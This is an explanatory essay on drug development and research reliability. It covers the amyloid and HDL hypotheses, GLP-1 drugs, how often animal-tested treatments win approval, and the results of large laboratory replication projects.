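The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques of a protein called amyloid-beta and tangles of another called tau. According to the amyloid hypothesis, amyloid builds up first, and this leads to the tangles, the death of nerve cells and dementia. If so, removing amyloid or preventing it from forming should slow the decline.

Semagacestat blocked gamma-secretase, an enzyme that helps to produce amyloid. In Phase II, it lowered amyloid in the blood over 14 weeks. Eli Lilly then enrolled more than 1,500 patients in an 18-month trial but stopped it early because those on the drug were declining faster than those on placebo. They also had at least twice the risk of skin cancer. Gamma-secretase also processes other proteins that cells need. Disrupting those may have caused the harm, so the trial isn't necessarily strong evidence against the amyloid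 hypothesis.

Companies also developed antibodies that bind to amyloid. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Haddad Santos and Pereira da Silva, 2026) lists how much plaque each one removed. The figures are in centiloids, a brain-scan scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 is typical of people with mild Alzheimer's dementia. The trials used somewhat different cut-offs for counting a patient as clear of plaque.

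| Antibody | Plaque removed | Patients clear of plaque | Effect on decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bapineuzumab, solanezumab, crenezumab | None or no significant change | – | No clear benefit |
| Gantenerumab (two trials) | 56 and 66 centiloids | 27% and 28% | No clear benefit |
| Aducanumab, high dose (two trials) | 54 and 64 centiloids | 31% and 48% | Benefit in one trial only |
| Lecanemab | 59 centiloids | 67% | 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale |
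| Donanemab | 88 centiloids | 80% | 0.67 points less on the same scale |

The first three antibodies did not remove plaque, so they could not test what happens when it disappears. Lecanemab and donanemab did remove it, and both won full approval in the United States. Their benefit is modest. Over 18 months, lecanemab slowed decline by 27% and donanemab by 22%, according to *Use of anti–amyloid‐β monoclonal antibodies in persons with Down syndrome Alzheimer's disease*, which compares the short-term effect to that of older drugs that only treat symptoms. Haddad Santos and Pereira da Silva put the smallest difference that matters to patients at about 1 point in mild cognitive impairment and 2 points in mild dementia, though these thresholds come from symptomatic drugs. On scans, 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 24.0% on donanemab had brain swelling or fluid.

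Specialists still disagree about what these results mean for the hypothesis. A 2026 Cochrane review pooled 17 trials of all seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants, and concluded that removing amyloid does not bring a meaningful benefit. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, object that the antibodies are too different for an average to mean much. Haddad Santos and Pereira da Silva argue more narrowly that an average cannot show what removing plaque does if it includes drugs that left the plaque in place. The Cochrane reviewers, replying to Van Weehaeghe and colleagues' *Letter to the editor* (2026), say that gantenerumab and aducanumab also removed amyloid, and that the review also analysed each antibody separately.

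The narrower criticism seems right, but it does not justify the strong form of the hypothesis. Ackley and colleagues, cited by Haddad Santos and Pereira da Silva, estimate that each 10 centiloids of amyloid removed slows decline by about 0.06 points. Their estimate, which already uses data from gantenerumab's trials, implies that the drug should have slowed decline by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which a trial could easily miss. Amyloid therefore probably contributes to the decline, but removing it after symptoms begin helps only a little. Two trials in people who have amyloid but no symptoms, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 and AHEAD 3–45, will test whether earlier treatment works better. Neither had reported results by September 2026.

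Tau has become a serious alternative target. In November 2026, investigators presented interim Phase II results for the tau drug diranersen. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that after 96 weeks, patients on the best-performing dose had declined 38% less than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. That effect is larger than either approved antibody's, but it comes from the most favourable dose in a Phase II trial. Confirming this result would not refute the amyloid hypothesis, which places tau later in the same chain of events.

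### CETP inhibitors and "good" cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol in their blood have fewer heart attacks, which suggested that raising HDL would prevent them. CETP is an enzyme that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, the "bad" kind. Pfizer's torcetrapib blocked CETP, and in Phase II it raised HDL and lowered LDL, with small increases in blood pressure in some patients. In the Phase III trial of more than 15,000 people, those on torcetrapib were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die, according to the FDA report. Pfizer stopped the trial three years early.

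The result could plausibly mean either that raising HDL doesn't protect the heart or that torcetrapib had a toxic effect that hid the benefit, as the rise in blood pressure suggested. Several companies already had CETP inhibitors that didn't raise blood pressure, so their trials could help show which explanation was right. Roche's dalcetrapib raised HDL but hardly changed LDL, and Roche stopped its main trial in 2012 for lack of benefit. Lilly's evacetrapib more than doubled HDL but also failed to prevent heart attacks or strokes. In a trial of about 30,000 people that reported in 2017, 10.8% of those taking Merck's anacetrapib had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo. That reduction was about what the fall in LDL and related particles would predict, even if raising HDL had no benefit. Merck decided not to seek approval.

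So torcetrapib's own toxicity probably contributed to its failure, but the HDL hypothesis was still wrong, or at least much weaker than its supporters had believed. Anacetrapib worked, but for a different reason from the one that had attracted most companies to CETP, and it failed commercially. NewAmsterdam Pharma has since developed another CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, mainly to lower LDL, and in 2022 it began a trial of more than 9,000 people to test whether the drug prevents heart attacks and strokes. The company now says the drug may also combat Alzheimer's disease, according to a headline in BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Alzheimer's disease*.

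### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It prompts the pancreas to release insulin when blood sugar is high, and it reduces appetite. In the late 1980s, Pfizer funded work on GLP-1 as a diabetes treatment at a small Californian company, then dropped the project in about 1990. Jeffrey Flier, an endocrinologist who worked on it, has written that Pfizer doubted there was a market for any injected diabetes drug other than insulin. Another obstacle was technical: the natural hormone disappears from the blood within minutes.

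Other companies persisted. Novo Nordisk attached a fatty acid to a modified form of the hormone to make it last long enough for one injection a day, and the drug, liraglutide, won US approval for diabetes in 2010. Semaglutide, a weekly injection, followed in 2017 and later became a leading obesity drug. In July 2026 Lilly announced that retatrutide, which acts on the GLP-1 receptor and two others, had met the main goals of two more Phase III trials (dpa-AFX, *Eli Lilly's Retatrutide Meets Primary Endpoint In Phase 3 TRIUMPH-2 And TRIUMPH-3*, 2026). But the mechanism does not work for every disease. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk reported that semaglutide had failed to slow Alzheimer's disease in two large trials.

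Pfizer abandoned GLP-1 even though no trial had shown that it didn't work. In a table of reasons for failure, the project would count as a commercial decision. We learn little about the biology from such decisions, which make up much of the 23.5% of failures that Filipova and colleagues classed as non-biological.

### Why nobody knows how many good leads are lost

An abandoned lead that would have worked is a false negative. We know GLP-1 was one only because other companies kept working on it. When every company gives up on such a lead, nobody finds out that it would have worked. Filipova and colleagues likewise note that we can't tell how many of the compounds dropped after animal tests would have helped people, because nobody tries them in people.

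The few abandoned leads that someone later revives are not enough to tell us how many abandoned leads were good. Suppose companies abandon 100 leads, others revive 5, and 2 of those succeed. The share of good leads among the original 100 could be anywhere from 2% to 97%, depending on the 95 that nobody tried again. The 40% success rate among the revived leads is probably too high for the rest, because people return to the leads that look most promising. A fair estimate would require companies to pick some of their rejected leads at random and pay for full trials, which they have little reason to do.

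## How often do treatments that work in animals become approved treatments?

About 1 in 20 treatments tested in animals is eventually approved, according to the broadest count so far. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) gathered 122 systematic reviews that compared animal with human results. The reviews covered 54 diseases and 367 treatments, including operations, diets and behavioural therapies as well as drugs. For each treatment, they looked up the first animal study, the first study in people and the first randomised trial. They judged approval from FDA decisions and British and Swiss medical guidelines.

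New treatments take time to get through trials, so the main figures cover only the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old.

| Disease area | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
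| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |

The 5% depends heavily on the mix of diseases. Circulatory disease accounts for more than half of the treatments, probably because a single review of cardiac arrest covered 190 drugs. Outside circulatory disease, the rate was roughly one in ten, though Ineichen and colleagues found only 14 approved treatments in all. They also warn that the sample may be too favourable, because scientists may be more likely to review translation in fields where some treatments have already succeeded.

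Half of the treatments had not been tested in people, and about nine in ten of those that had been tested still had no approval. Drugs that enter Phase I fail at about the same rate, although many of these treatments were not new drugs.

Among treatments that progressed, the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to any human study, 7 years to a randomised trial and 10 years to approval. The slowest approval took 34 years, so some unapproved treatments may still be approved.

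### Why 86% agreement and 5% approval can both be true

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% agreement between positive results in animals and positive results in people. In *New study finds that “just 5% of animal-tested drugs” make it to*, an article for the British advocacy group Understanding Animal Research, Magee (2024) took this to mean that 86% of positive animal results were confirmed in later human trials. But the figure is the share of human studies that were positive divided by the share of animal studies that were positive. If 80% of a drug's animal studies are positive and 69% of its human studies are, the ratio is 0.86. A drug with positive results in only 20% of its animal studies and 20% of its human studies would have a ratio of 1, or perfect agreement.

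The comparison covered 62 treatments, each with at least five animal studies. Of the 1,496 animal studies, 79% were positive, compared with 62% of 515 human studies and 50% of 220 randomised trials. The 0.86 is a weighted average of the ratios for individual treatments, so it differs from 62 divided by 79. Dividing the randomised-trial share by the animal-study share gives about 0.64, so agreement is weaker where the human evidence is better.

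Suppose 100 treatments go through the system at roughly these rates. Fifty never reach people, so there is no human result to compare with the animal one. The other 50 enter early human studies, mostly small and uncontrolled. Ineichen and colleagues accepted each study's own conclusion about whether the treatment had worked, on any outcome. At a rate of 62%, about 31 of the 50 would look promising. Forty treatments go on to a randomised trial, where about 20 have positive results, but only 5 are approved.

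The other 15 can lack approval for several reasons. A larger trial may contradict the first one, or the benefit may be too small for a regulator to accept. Some are still in testing. Others have no company willing to pay for the decisive trial, which may be a problem for cheap substances such as melatonin. Melatonin did well in animals and in early stroke trials, but it has not become a standard treatment for stroke.

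Some of the agreement may also come from the 49 treatments, almost a third of those tested in people, whose first animal study came after the first human trial. Scientists who already know that a treatment helps patients have good reason to look for the same effect in animals, and finding it does little to show that animal studies predict human results.

High agreement and high approval also do not go together. The agreement ratio was 0.88 for circulatory disease, where 1% of treatments were approved, and 0.66 for cancer, where 20% were, though the cancer ratio is based on only three treatments. The approval rate is more useful than the agreement ratio for deciding how much to trust a new result in mice.

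### Objections from defenders of animal research

Magee also objects that animal studies are one small part of drug development. Cell tests, chemistry and computer models also help to select candidates, so a candidate's failure does not reflect on the animal work alone. *Industry survey challenges the 90% failure rate of animal tests*, from the European Animal Research Association (EARA), supports this with a survey of 45 drug companies, of which 98% used cell models and 84% computer models. EARA's members include Ineichen's centre in Zurich. In an earlier response, EARA cited Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, who noted that many treatments fail between the larger human trials and approval, for reasons that may have little to do with animals.

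These objections are sound, and even some opponents of animal testing accept them. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026) argues for replacing animal experiments but agrees that the 5% measures the whole pipeline, and that lack of money, manufacturing problems and poor trial design also end projects. Sueur adds, reasonably, that when a drug fails because it doesn't work or is unexpectedly toxic, the animal studies were misleading.

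Magee's claim about safety is weaker. Citing a 2017 study by the IQ Consortium, a group of drug companies, Magee writes that animal studies predict safety in the first human trials about 86% of the time. (The match with the other 86% is a coincidence.) Filipova and colleagues report that this figure is the study's negative predictive value, meaning that when animals showed no toxicity, people showed none in 86% of cases. When animals did show toxicity, people showed it in only 43% of cases, and the animal studies caught 48% of the toxicities found in people. Together with the study's specificity of 84%, these figures imply that people showed no toxicity in about 80% of cases, so someone who predicted "safe" every time, without testing any animals, would have been right that often.

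### Other attempts to count

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2003) followed up 101 articles published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, in which researchers said that a discovery held clear promise for treatment or prevention. By 2002, 27 of the discoveries had led to a randomised trial and 19 to a positive one. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those widely. As in Ineichen and colleagues' data, most trials were positive, but only about 5% of the discoveries had led to an approved treatment after two decades.

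*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and damage to the brain, spinal cord or lungs. It found 1,257 studies in rodents and rabbits from 1990 to 2010, and 20% of them showed evidence of progress to human trials. Those studies covered 83 drugs with enough human data to classify.

| Outcome | Drugs |
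|---|---|
| Approved as a new kind of drug for the use tested in animals | 3 |
| Approved for that use, with qualifications (for example, not the first of its kind) | 4 |
| Approved only for a different use | 29 |
| Approved only in certain countries | 5 |
| Failed in trials | 15 |
| Not approved | 27 |

The rate of 3 in 83, or 3.6%, applies to drugs that had already reached trials, so the rate for everything tested in these animals must be lower. It is also a strict measure, because some of the 29 drugs approved for a different use, such as statins, were already on sale, and their makers may have had little reason to seek approval for injuries.

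Entwistle and colleagues point out that the four treatments whose animal studies most often led to trials (minocycline, cooling the body, erythropoietin and progesterone) all failed or gave inconclusive results. Progesterone for brain injury did well in dozens of rodent studies, then showed no benefit in two Phase III trials with a total of about 2,000 patients. Entwistle and colleagues suggest that many positive animal studies may be a warning sign, because they can reflect selective publication. Four cases are weak evidence for this, because if one treatment in ten succeeds, four chosen at random will all fail about two-thirds of the time.

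Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Animal to human translation*, collected 121 publications that compared animal results with human ones and found success rates from 0% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from what was compared. Of the publications, 77 examined how the body absorbs and clears a drug, 28 examined safety, and only 16 examined efficacy or translation in general. The results for efficacy also varied by disease. For the same five pancreatitis treatments, 81% of animal studies were positive but only 7.7% of human studies were. For eight drugs for alcohol abuse, the shares were 92% and 74%. Leenaars and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high and much of the evidence to be old, so an average across these publications would not mean much.

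### Stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and researchers have spent decades looking for drugs to protect the brain cells it deprives of blood. *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke* (O'Collins et al., 2006) compared the 114 treatments that doctors had tried in patients with 912 that had been tested only in the laboratory. In animals with a blocked artery, the treatments tried in patients had improved outcomes by 31% on average and the others by 24%, which was not a significant difference. Developers had apparently not picked the treatments with the best animal results. It's therefore unclear how much the failures in patients count against the animal models, since better candidates may never have been tried in patients.

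NXY-059, a drug meant to remove harmful molecules called free radicals, had shown substantial promise in animals. Gawrylewski reports in *The Trouble with Animal Models* that the drug's second Phase III trial failed in October 2006.

Ineichen and colleagues describe a later review of 37 stroke treatments, which covered 209 animal studies, 75 early clinical trials and 50 Phase III trials. The benefit shrank from the animal studies to the early trials, and again from the early trials to Phase III. The review attributed this to animal studies without randomisation or blinding, to differences in what the studies measured, and to samples that were too small in both the animal studies and the early trials. Since the benefit also shrank between two kinds of human trial, differences between species can't be the whole explanation.

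### ALS

In ALS, the published benefits of treatments in mice often disappeared in further tests in mice. The standard ALS mouse carries many copies of a mutated human gene, SOD1, which causes some inherited cases of the disease. Scott and colleagues (2008), in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model of ALS*, counted at least 50 publications reporting that a treatment had extended the lives of these mice. Of those treatments, only riluzole had also helped patients.

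Scott and colleagues analysed the records of 5,429 of these mice to find out what else affected how long they lived. Survival depended on a mouse's sex, its litter and the number of copies of the gene it carried. Some mice also died of causes unrelated to ALS. Females of this strain live slightly longer than males, so if a treated group of ten contains seven females and the untreated group only three, a useless drug will seem to extend life.

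The team then retested eight drugs from the earlier publications, including minocycline and riluzole, in larger groups balanced for these factors. None lengthened the animals' lives. Scott and colleagues concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise. Most of these drugs probably hadn't worked in mice either, so their failure in patients can be explained without a difference between mice and people. The riluzole result points to a different problem, because the drug modestly helps patients but this test would have rejected it.

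### Faults in the design of animal studies

Flaws in the design of animal studies can make a useless treatment look good. Without randomisation, a researcher may put the livelier animals in the treated group, perhaps without noticing. Without blinding, the person scoring the results knows which animals received the drug and may count a borderline case as an improvement. In small groups, a few unusual animals can determine the result.

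Other flaws in animal studies make even a real effect a poor predictor of how a drug will work in people. Researchers often test stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, but stroke patients are usually old and have other diseases. In the cardiac arrest studies that Ineichen and colleagues cite, animals received the drug about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, while patients received it after about 19.4 minutes.

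Such faults are very common. Entwistle and colleagues found adequate randomisation in 18% of the 1,257 injury studies, and adequate blinding of those who assessed the results in 34%. Most of the other papers didn't report enough detail to tell. Reporting has improved slowly. In Danish studies that Entwistle and colleagues cite, the share reporting randomisation rose from 24% in 2009 to 41% in 2018, and the share reporting blinded assessment rose from 24% to 38%.

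It is less clear how much improving the designs would help. Sueur notes that more rigorous animal studies find smaller effects, and concludes that the gap between species must be real. That doesn't quite follow, because if careful studies find smaller effects by removing false ones, they would rule out more useless drugs, and the drugs that passed should do better in people. To check this, researchers would need to compare how drugs backed by careful and careless animal studies fared in human trials. The closest evidence is an analysis by Hackam and Redelmeier, which Leenaars and colleagues summarise. It followed highly cited animal studies, about a third of which led to randomised trials in people. The quality of a study's methods did not predict successful translation, but a dose–response gradient (a larger effect at a larger dose) did.

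Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018) argue in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* that most animal models are bound to fail. The ALS study suggests this is too sweeping, because many failures that seem to be caused by differences between species may instead come from unreliable experiments.

### Are animal models to blame for failures in trials?

About 90% of drugs fail in trials, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to animal models. The Academy of Medical Sciences (2026) attributes the failures largely to cell and animal models that don't capture the complexity of disease in patients. Filipova and colleagues wrote in the summary of their synthesis that 77% of failures had biological causes, "highlighting limits of animal testing".

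Groenen objected in a letter to the journal, and Filipova and colleagues replied in September 2026. Groenen argues that drugs mostly fail for lack of efficacy because people choose the wrong target, disease, dose or trial design, often without understanding the disease well enough. Groenen expects tests on human cells to have the same weakness, because scientists still would not know which mechanism matters in patients. Groenen also thinks economics keeps the failure rate steady, as companies stop doubtful projects early, regulators ask for more and the remaining diseases are harder to treat. Groenen cites AstraZeneca as evidence that better decisions help. The company raised its success rate from 4% to 19% after overhauling how it chose and tested drugs.

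Filipova and colleagues reply that they never called animal models the root cause of failure, and that their study did not measure how well animals predict human results. They accept that poor decisions contribute to failure but say Groenen has not shown that these are the main cause. They add that AstraZeneca's overhaul included tests on human tissue models as well as better choices of target and patients, so one can't tell from it which change made the difference. They also argue that human cells can help to identify the right target, because using them avoids differences between species.

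Both sides have interests in the outcome. Filipova's co-authors include campaigners against animal testing, developers of alternatives and Ritskes-Hoitinga, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on models that are bound to fail. She also sits on the editorial board of the journal that published the exchange, though she took no part in reviewing the reply. On the other side, Understanding Animal Research and EARA exist to defend animal research. These interests are a reason to rely more on the counts than on the conclusions, though they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

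The failure rate in trials does not show how well animal tests pick out drugs that work in people, because it leaves out the candidates the tests rejected. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidates, of which 20 would work in people. Animal tests pass 100 candidates, including 10 that would work. Then 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail, but the tests have raised the success rate from 2% to 10%. Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 would work, and the animal tests are useless and pass 100 at random. About 10 of those will work, so about 90% fail again, but this time the tests have not improved the success rate and have rejected about 90 drugs that would have worked.

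Filipova and colleagues point out that the studies Groenen cites in favour of animal testing have the same gap. Closing it would mean giving people drugs that had failed or caused harm in animals, which regulators would rarely allow.

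## How often do published laboratory findings hold up when repeated?

When scientists repeat published laboratory experiments on a large scale, most of the success rates they report are between 10% and 45%. The rate depends on which findings they choose and what they count as success. The evidence on effect size is more consistent. In the two largest projects that measured it, the effects were nearly always smaller than those first published.

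### Checks by drug companies

Drug companies often try to repeat an academic finding before they invest in it. In 2011, scientists at Bayer reported on 67 projects from the previous four years, 47 of them in cancer. They asked 23 laboratory heads how the company's own data compared with the published data. The two agreed completely in 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, discrepancies delayed the project or, more often, ended it. Complete agreement is a demanding standard, because a project could presumably miss it over a single important result.

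*Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) describes a similar effort at Amgen, another drug company. Over about a decade, its scientists tried to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" cancer papers and succeeded with 6, or 11%. They chose the papers because they reported something completely new, so the rate may not apply to more routine work. They also tested the findings in additional models, because a drug programme needs an effect that appears in more than one experimental set-up. When they could not confirm a finding, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the work under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' laboratory.

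In the six confirmed papers, the researchers had paid close attention to controls, materials and possible bias, and had described all their data. In the others, the people analysing the results often knew which samples had received the treatment, and many of these papers showed the result of only one experiment. Some of the findings that Amgen could not confirm had already led to hundreds of further papers, and some had led to clinical trials.

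Outsiders can't check either company's result because, for commercial reasons, the companies released very little about which studies had failed or how they had repeated them. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) makes this criticism. It is therefore unclear how many of Amgen's 47 failures were false findings rather than real effects that appeared only in the original model. The two companies may have tested some of the same papers, so their results may not be entirely independent.

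### The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology

In 2013 a group of researchers began a similar exercise in public, planning to repeat 193 of the main experiments from 53 high-impact cancer papers published from 2010 to 2012. Outside experts reviewed each protocol before the experiments began, and the journal eLife agreed to publish the results whether or not they matched the originals. By 2020 the team had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

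*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why the team did not repeat the rest of the experiments. The data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. For 68%, the team got no data even after asking the original researchers. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, omitting facts such as how many cells were injected into each mouse. The original researchers were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or did not reply.

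Even with reviewed protocols, 51 of the 76 experiments that the team started needed changes, and the team managed to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. One experiment required cancer cells in which at least 80% had taken up a particular gene. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached that level and gave up. The original claim that killing certain cells would shrink the tumour remains untested.

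The completed experiments may therefore be an unrepresentative sample. Researchers who are confident of a result may be more willing to share their data and materials, in which case the findings from the abandoned experiments would have replicated less often. But complicated experiments are also harder to finish, and their findings are not necessarily less true.

The 50 experiments covered 158 effects, because one experiment can measure several things, such as tumour size and survival. For the 97 positive effects that the original papers had reported as numbers and tested statistically, the median effect size fell 85% when the experiments were repeated, from 2.96 to 0.43 on a standardised scale. The repeat found a smaller effect for 94 of the 97. If the original estimates had been accurate, only about half should have been smaller.

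Findings from animal experiments replicated much less often than findings from cells. Repeat experiments found a statistically significant effect in the same direction for 12% of the animal effects and 54% of the others. But effects shrank by a similar proportion in both groups, 84% in animals and 78% in the rest. The animal experiments had originally reported smaller effects, so the effects left in the repeats were smaller too. The size of the original effect therefore predicted replication better than whether the finding came from mice or cells.

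### How the measure of success changes the rate

Suppose a laboratory reports that blocking enzyme E reduces liver scarring in mice by 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 70%. The interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data. A second laboratory repeats the experiment with more mice and finds a 12% reduction, with an interval from –2% (slightly more scarring) to 26%.

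The table below applies six common measures of success to this example and to the positive effects in the cancer project. One uses a prediction interval, which is wider than a confidence interval because it also allows for chance variation in the repeat. Another combines the original and repeat results, giving more weight to the more precise one.

| Measure of success | Imaginary repeat | Cancer project |
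|---|---|---|
| The effect is in the same direction | Passes | 80% |
| The combined result is significant | Passes (17%, interval 4% to 30%) | 62% |
| The repeat is inside the original's prediction interval | Passes (7% to 73%) | 58% |
| The repeat is inside the original's confidence interval | Passes | 43% |
| The repeat is significant, in the same direction | Fails | 43% |
| The original is inside the repeat's confidence interval | Fails | 18% |

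The first rate is based on 101 effects and the others on 97. Depending on which rate is cited, the same experiments can support the claim that four-fifths of findings replicated or that fewer than a fifth did.

Each measure has a weakness. A useless drug would pass the same-direction test half the time. The combined result includes the original experiment, so an exaggerated first estimate can make up for a weak repeat. A small, noisy original study has wide intervals, and a repeat can fall inside them even if there is no effect. The significance test depends on how large the repeat experiment is. The last measure in the table is the strictest here, partly because the repeats were usually larger and more precise than the originals. It can reject a finding that is real but smaller than first reported.

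The project's summary left out the same-direction test and counted a finding as replicated if it passed at least three of the other five. By that measure, 39 of the 97 positive effects (40%) replicated, as did 12 of the 15 findings of no effect. Of the positive effects, 13 passed all five tests and 21 failed all five.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure whether a replication succeeded, according to *Evaluation of replication success* (2026). *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (2025) examined 49 papers on large-scale reproducibility efforts and found that only 23 clearly defined reproducibility. For someone deciding whether to pursue a lead, the size of the effect in the repeat experiment is probably more useful than whether the replication was judged a success. A drug that cuts scarring by 12% may not be worth developing, even if one that cuts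 it by 40% would be.

### The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative

The companies and the cancer project chose prominent papers. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026) instead drew experiments from a broad range of papers published by Brazilian researchers between 1998 and 2017. The experiments used three common methods: the MTT assay, which uses a dye to estimate how many cells are alive; RT-PCR, which measures how active a gene is; and the elevated plus maze, which tests anxiety in rodents.

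The coordinators selected 20 experiments for each method and assigned each experiment to three laboratories. From each paper they took the first statistically significant comparison that met their criteria, if the materials could be bought and a repeat would cost no more than about $1,300. The laboratories wrote their protocols without seeing the original results. They used enough samples to give each repeat a 95% chance of detecting the published effect, assuming the measurements varied no more than in the original.

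56 laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments. A committee that did not know the results rejected 53 of the replications, for example because a laboratory had departed too far from the protocol or tested too few samples. That left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments.

| Measure of success | Experiments that passed |
|---|---|
| Original effect inside the repeats' combined prediction interval | 17 of 39 (44%) |
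| At least half of the laboratories judged their repeat a success | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| Combined repeats inside the original's confidence interval | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| At least half of the repeats significant, in the same direction | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| Combined repeats significant, in the same direction | 9 of 45 (20%) |

The rates changed little when the coordinators put the rejected replications back in. They also calculated the success rate using many combinations of measures, samples and statistical methods. The results ranged from 0% to 78%, with a median of 25%, and the middle half lay between 19% and 33%.

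In the typical original experiment, the average in one group was 80% higher than in the other. In the repeats, the difference was 8%. Put another way, the published ratio between the two groups was 1.71 times the repeated one in the median. (The paper's abstract says that the ratios were 58% lower in the repeats. This seems to be a slip, because 1 divided by 1.71 is 0.58, which is a drop of 42%.)

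The three methods differed in how much effects shrank and probably in why.

| | MTT | RT-PCR | Plus maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published effect as a multiple of the repeated one (median) | 1.51 | 1.75 | 2.01 |
| Scatter in the original as a share of scatter in the repeats (median) | 85% | 28% | 74% |
| Repeats that departed from the protocol | 88% | 98% | 100% |

In the RT-PCR experiments, measurements varied nearly four times as much in the repeats as in the originals. Many of these repeats were too imprecise to detect the published effect, so their failure is weak evidence against it. The new laboratories may have had less control over the technique, or the original papers may have understated the variation, for instance by dropping unusual values or mislabelling error bars. In the MTT and maze experiments, the repeats were usually precise enough, and the effects that failed to reach significance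 were closer to zero. Those original findings are more likely to be false, or true only under narrow conditions.

Measured by significance, the Brazilian success rate was about half that of the cancer project. Nobody has done a similar study of another country, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Brazilian research is less reliable. The cancer project concentrated on the most important results in each paper and often had help from the original authors. The Brazilian coordinators took the first significant comparison, which was sometimes a preliminary experiment or a low dose, so a failure does not always undermine the paper's main conclusion. But the laboratories doing the repeats were much like those that had published the originals, so Brazilian laboratories have difficulty reproducing one another's work, whichever side made the mistakes.

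Other replication projects have mostly had low success rates too. Besides the retests of ALS drugs in mice, a programme on spinal cord injury repeated 12 studies and clearly replicated only two, one of them with a much weaker effect. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025) reports that 28% of studies replicated, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49% of papers did. Mundinger and colleagues repeated studies of insect behaviour in several laboratories, and the University of Jena reports that replication problems seemed less severe in that field than in other areas of science.

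### Checking claims against later research

Repeating experiments is expensive, but findings can also be checked against later research. Specialists in fruit-fly immunity did this for nearly all the major papers in their field, covering 1,006 major claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011. They judged that 61% of the claims had held up and 7% had not. Another 24% remained untested, and the rest had partial or mixed support.

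These totals include 45 claims that nobody had followed up until the project tested them in new experiments. Before those experiments, later papers had confirmed about 600 claims and contradicted 31, so 95% of the claims that the literature had settled were right. But 38 of the 45 claims failed in the new experiments. The team had chosen 31 of the 45 because they looked suspicious, and all of those failed. It had chosen the other 14 because they were easy to test, and 7 of those failed.

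Two things help explain the gap between 95% and 50%. Scientists tend to build on claims they believe, and if a claim fails in their own experiments, they may drop it without publishing the failure. A long absence of follow-up papers can therefore be a warning. A later paper may also confirm a claim by another method even if the original experiment would not give the same result again.

A new claim is best compared with all 1,006 claims, because nobody knows yet whether other scientists will follow it up. If half of the 240 claims still untested are wrong, about 19% of the field's claims were wrong and 73% were right. These estimates are rough because they depend on 14 experiments and on the specialists' reading of their own field. Even so, 73% is far higher than the success rates in cancer or in Brazil. Fruit-fly researchers have powerful genetic tools and share materials readily, which may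 explain part of the difference, and the rest may come from the more forgiving test.

The projects give no reason to trust a lead more because it appeared in a prestigious journal. In the fruit-fly project, 12.9% of claims in Science, Nature and Cell failed, compared with 5.8% in journals with low or medium impact, perhaps partly because other scientists test prominent claims more often. Bayer found no link between a journal's prestige and whether its findings held up. The Brazilian Initiative found none either, though most of its papers came from low-impact journals.

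### Could the repeats be at fault?

Scientists whose findings fail to replicate often reply that the new team lacked the necessary skill, and there is some evidence for this. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (Rotter, Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 German projects that each repeated promising work in at least two laboratories. Established protocols sometimes failed unexpectedly when a partner laboratory tried them. In Brazil, effects shrank somewhat more in replications that a committee, which had not seen the results, judged to have departed further from the protocol. Teams with more experience found slightly stronger effects. Both correlations were weak and, with so many comparisons, could be due to chance.

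These projects' methods may also understate how often the original findings hold up. An academic laboratory learning a new technique usually adjusts it over several attempts. The Brazilian laboratories had to settle most of the details in advance, and many said they could not have foreseen the problems without prior experience with the model. This probably makes the success rate too low, but letting laboratories adjust an experiment until it matches the published result would make the rate too high.

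However, lack of skill is a poor explanation for most of the failures. Amgen repeated some experiments under the original authors' direction and still confirmed only 6 of 53 papers. In the cancer project, findings were not consistently more likely to replicate when the original authors had given better answers to the team's questions. Replication rates also didn't differ consistently between commercial laboratories and university facilities. With only 50 experiments, the project could have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected a large one.

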